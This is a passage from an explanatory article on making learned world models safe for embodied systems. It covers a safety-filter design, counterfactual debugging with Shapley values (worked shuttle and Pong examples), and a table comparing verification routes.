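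*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) proposes limiting how much a safety case relies on any learned model. In its design, the model passes its predictions, its uncertainty and any unresolved assumptions to a separate safety filter, which accepts, changes or rejects the proposed action. If the current evidence does not support an assumption, such as good grip on the road, the system can gather more information or decline to act. The safety conclusions still depend on assumptions about the dynamics and the operating conditions, as they do for a designed simulator.

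### Finding the errors that mattered

All learned models make errors, but most of them are harmless. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, a May 2026 technical report by Li, Lee and colleagues at Columbia University, presents a way to find the harmful ones. The method starts with a controller that did well in a world model but badly in reality. It takes the record of the real run, replaces what happened at some steps with the world model's predictions for those steps, and runs the rest forward. If the result improves, the difference between the model and reality at those steps helped cause the failure.

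Errors can overlap, so the method divides the blame using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result among the players. Suppose the shuttle stops 5 m too far along the road because the real brakes engage late and the real road is slippery, while its world model assumed neither. Removing only the delay would save 2 m, removing only the slipperiness would save 4 m, and removing both would save 5 m. The Shapley value averages what each correction adds when it comes first and when it comes second:

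delay: (2 + (5 − 4)) / 2 = 1.5 m

slippery road: (4 + (5 − 2)) / 2 = 3.5 m

The two shares add up to the full 5 m. A run with thousands of steps has too many combinations to try, so the method splits the run in half, discards any half that makes no difference, and keeps splitting what remains.

In one test, a program trained to play the video game Pong scored 21 points in the original game but 15 in a version where the screen sometimes went black. The method traced the drop to two of the blackouts, at steps 536 and 1311. The first did not affect the score until about step 600, so checking only the moments just before the lost point would have missed the cause. For runs of 300 steps, the method needed 34 reruns, while the same calculation without the splitting needed about 4,200. It also found planted errors in a simple grid world in runs of up to a million steps.

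None of these tests used a learned world model. They used an ordinary simulator in its place, and a modified copy of that simulator in place of the real world. The method also assumes that only a few errors matter and that they all push the result in the same direction. A more basic problem is that, after replacing a step, the method has to continue the real run from a situation that never occurred. Li and colleagues could do this because they could save and restore any state of their games. Nobody can restore a street to the moment before an accident, so the shuttle's engineers would need a designed simulator to stand in for the street, and their diagnosis would be only as good as that simulator.

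Training can also make a network's internal state easier to use, as it did for the Rayworld networks that learned from changing viewpoints. But greater accuracy alone is not enough because, according to *Towards Safe World Models*, an error in a world model's observations, memory or predictions can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates.

### What each route recovers

| Route | Counterfactual queries | Known coverage | Stable meaning | Checkable consistency | Cost and present limits |
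|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about goals (Richens and colleagues) | Effects of actions, but not what would have happened in a particular past event | An error bound for every transition, but weak for rare events | Yes, because users name the states and actions | Yes, for example by adding up the probabilities | Needs a capable agent, a finite and fully visible world, and a huge number of questions |
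| Translation into code (Michaud and colleagues; Huang and colleagues) | Yes, but according to the network's own rules | Good for the program's rules; agreement with the network rests on samples | Within one version; each update needs a new translation | Yes, on the program | Works on small networks that have learned simple tasks well |
| Program written by a language model (Delgrange) | Yes, if its causal assumptions are right | Countable, but needs validation against the real world | Yes, because the code is separate from the network | Yes | Need not match what the network uses; Delgrange reports no results |
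| Learned model built for verification (Delgrange) | Only if it also has a causal structure | Abstraction error, but poorly known in unexplored regions | Only if developers fix what the states stand for | Yes, by a verifier | Requires a new kind of training; largely a proposal |
| Structural causal model (Zou and colleagues) | Yes, if the causal links are right | Explicit conditions for safe operation | Yes, because people define the variables | Yes, by people and machines | People must justify the links; shown only on examples |
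| Counterfactual debugging (Columbia) | Finds which errors changed an outcome | Shows where a model needs more data | Not addressed | Compares a model with its environment, step by step | Needs an environment that engineers can rerun; not yet tried on learned models |
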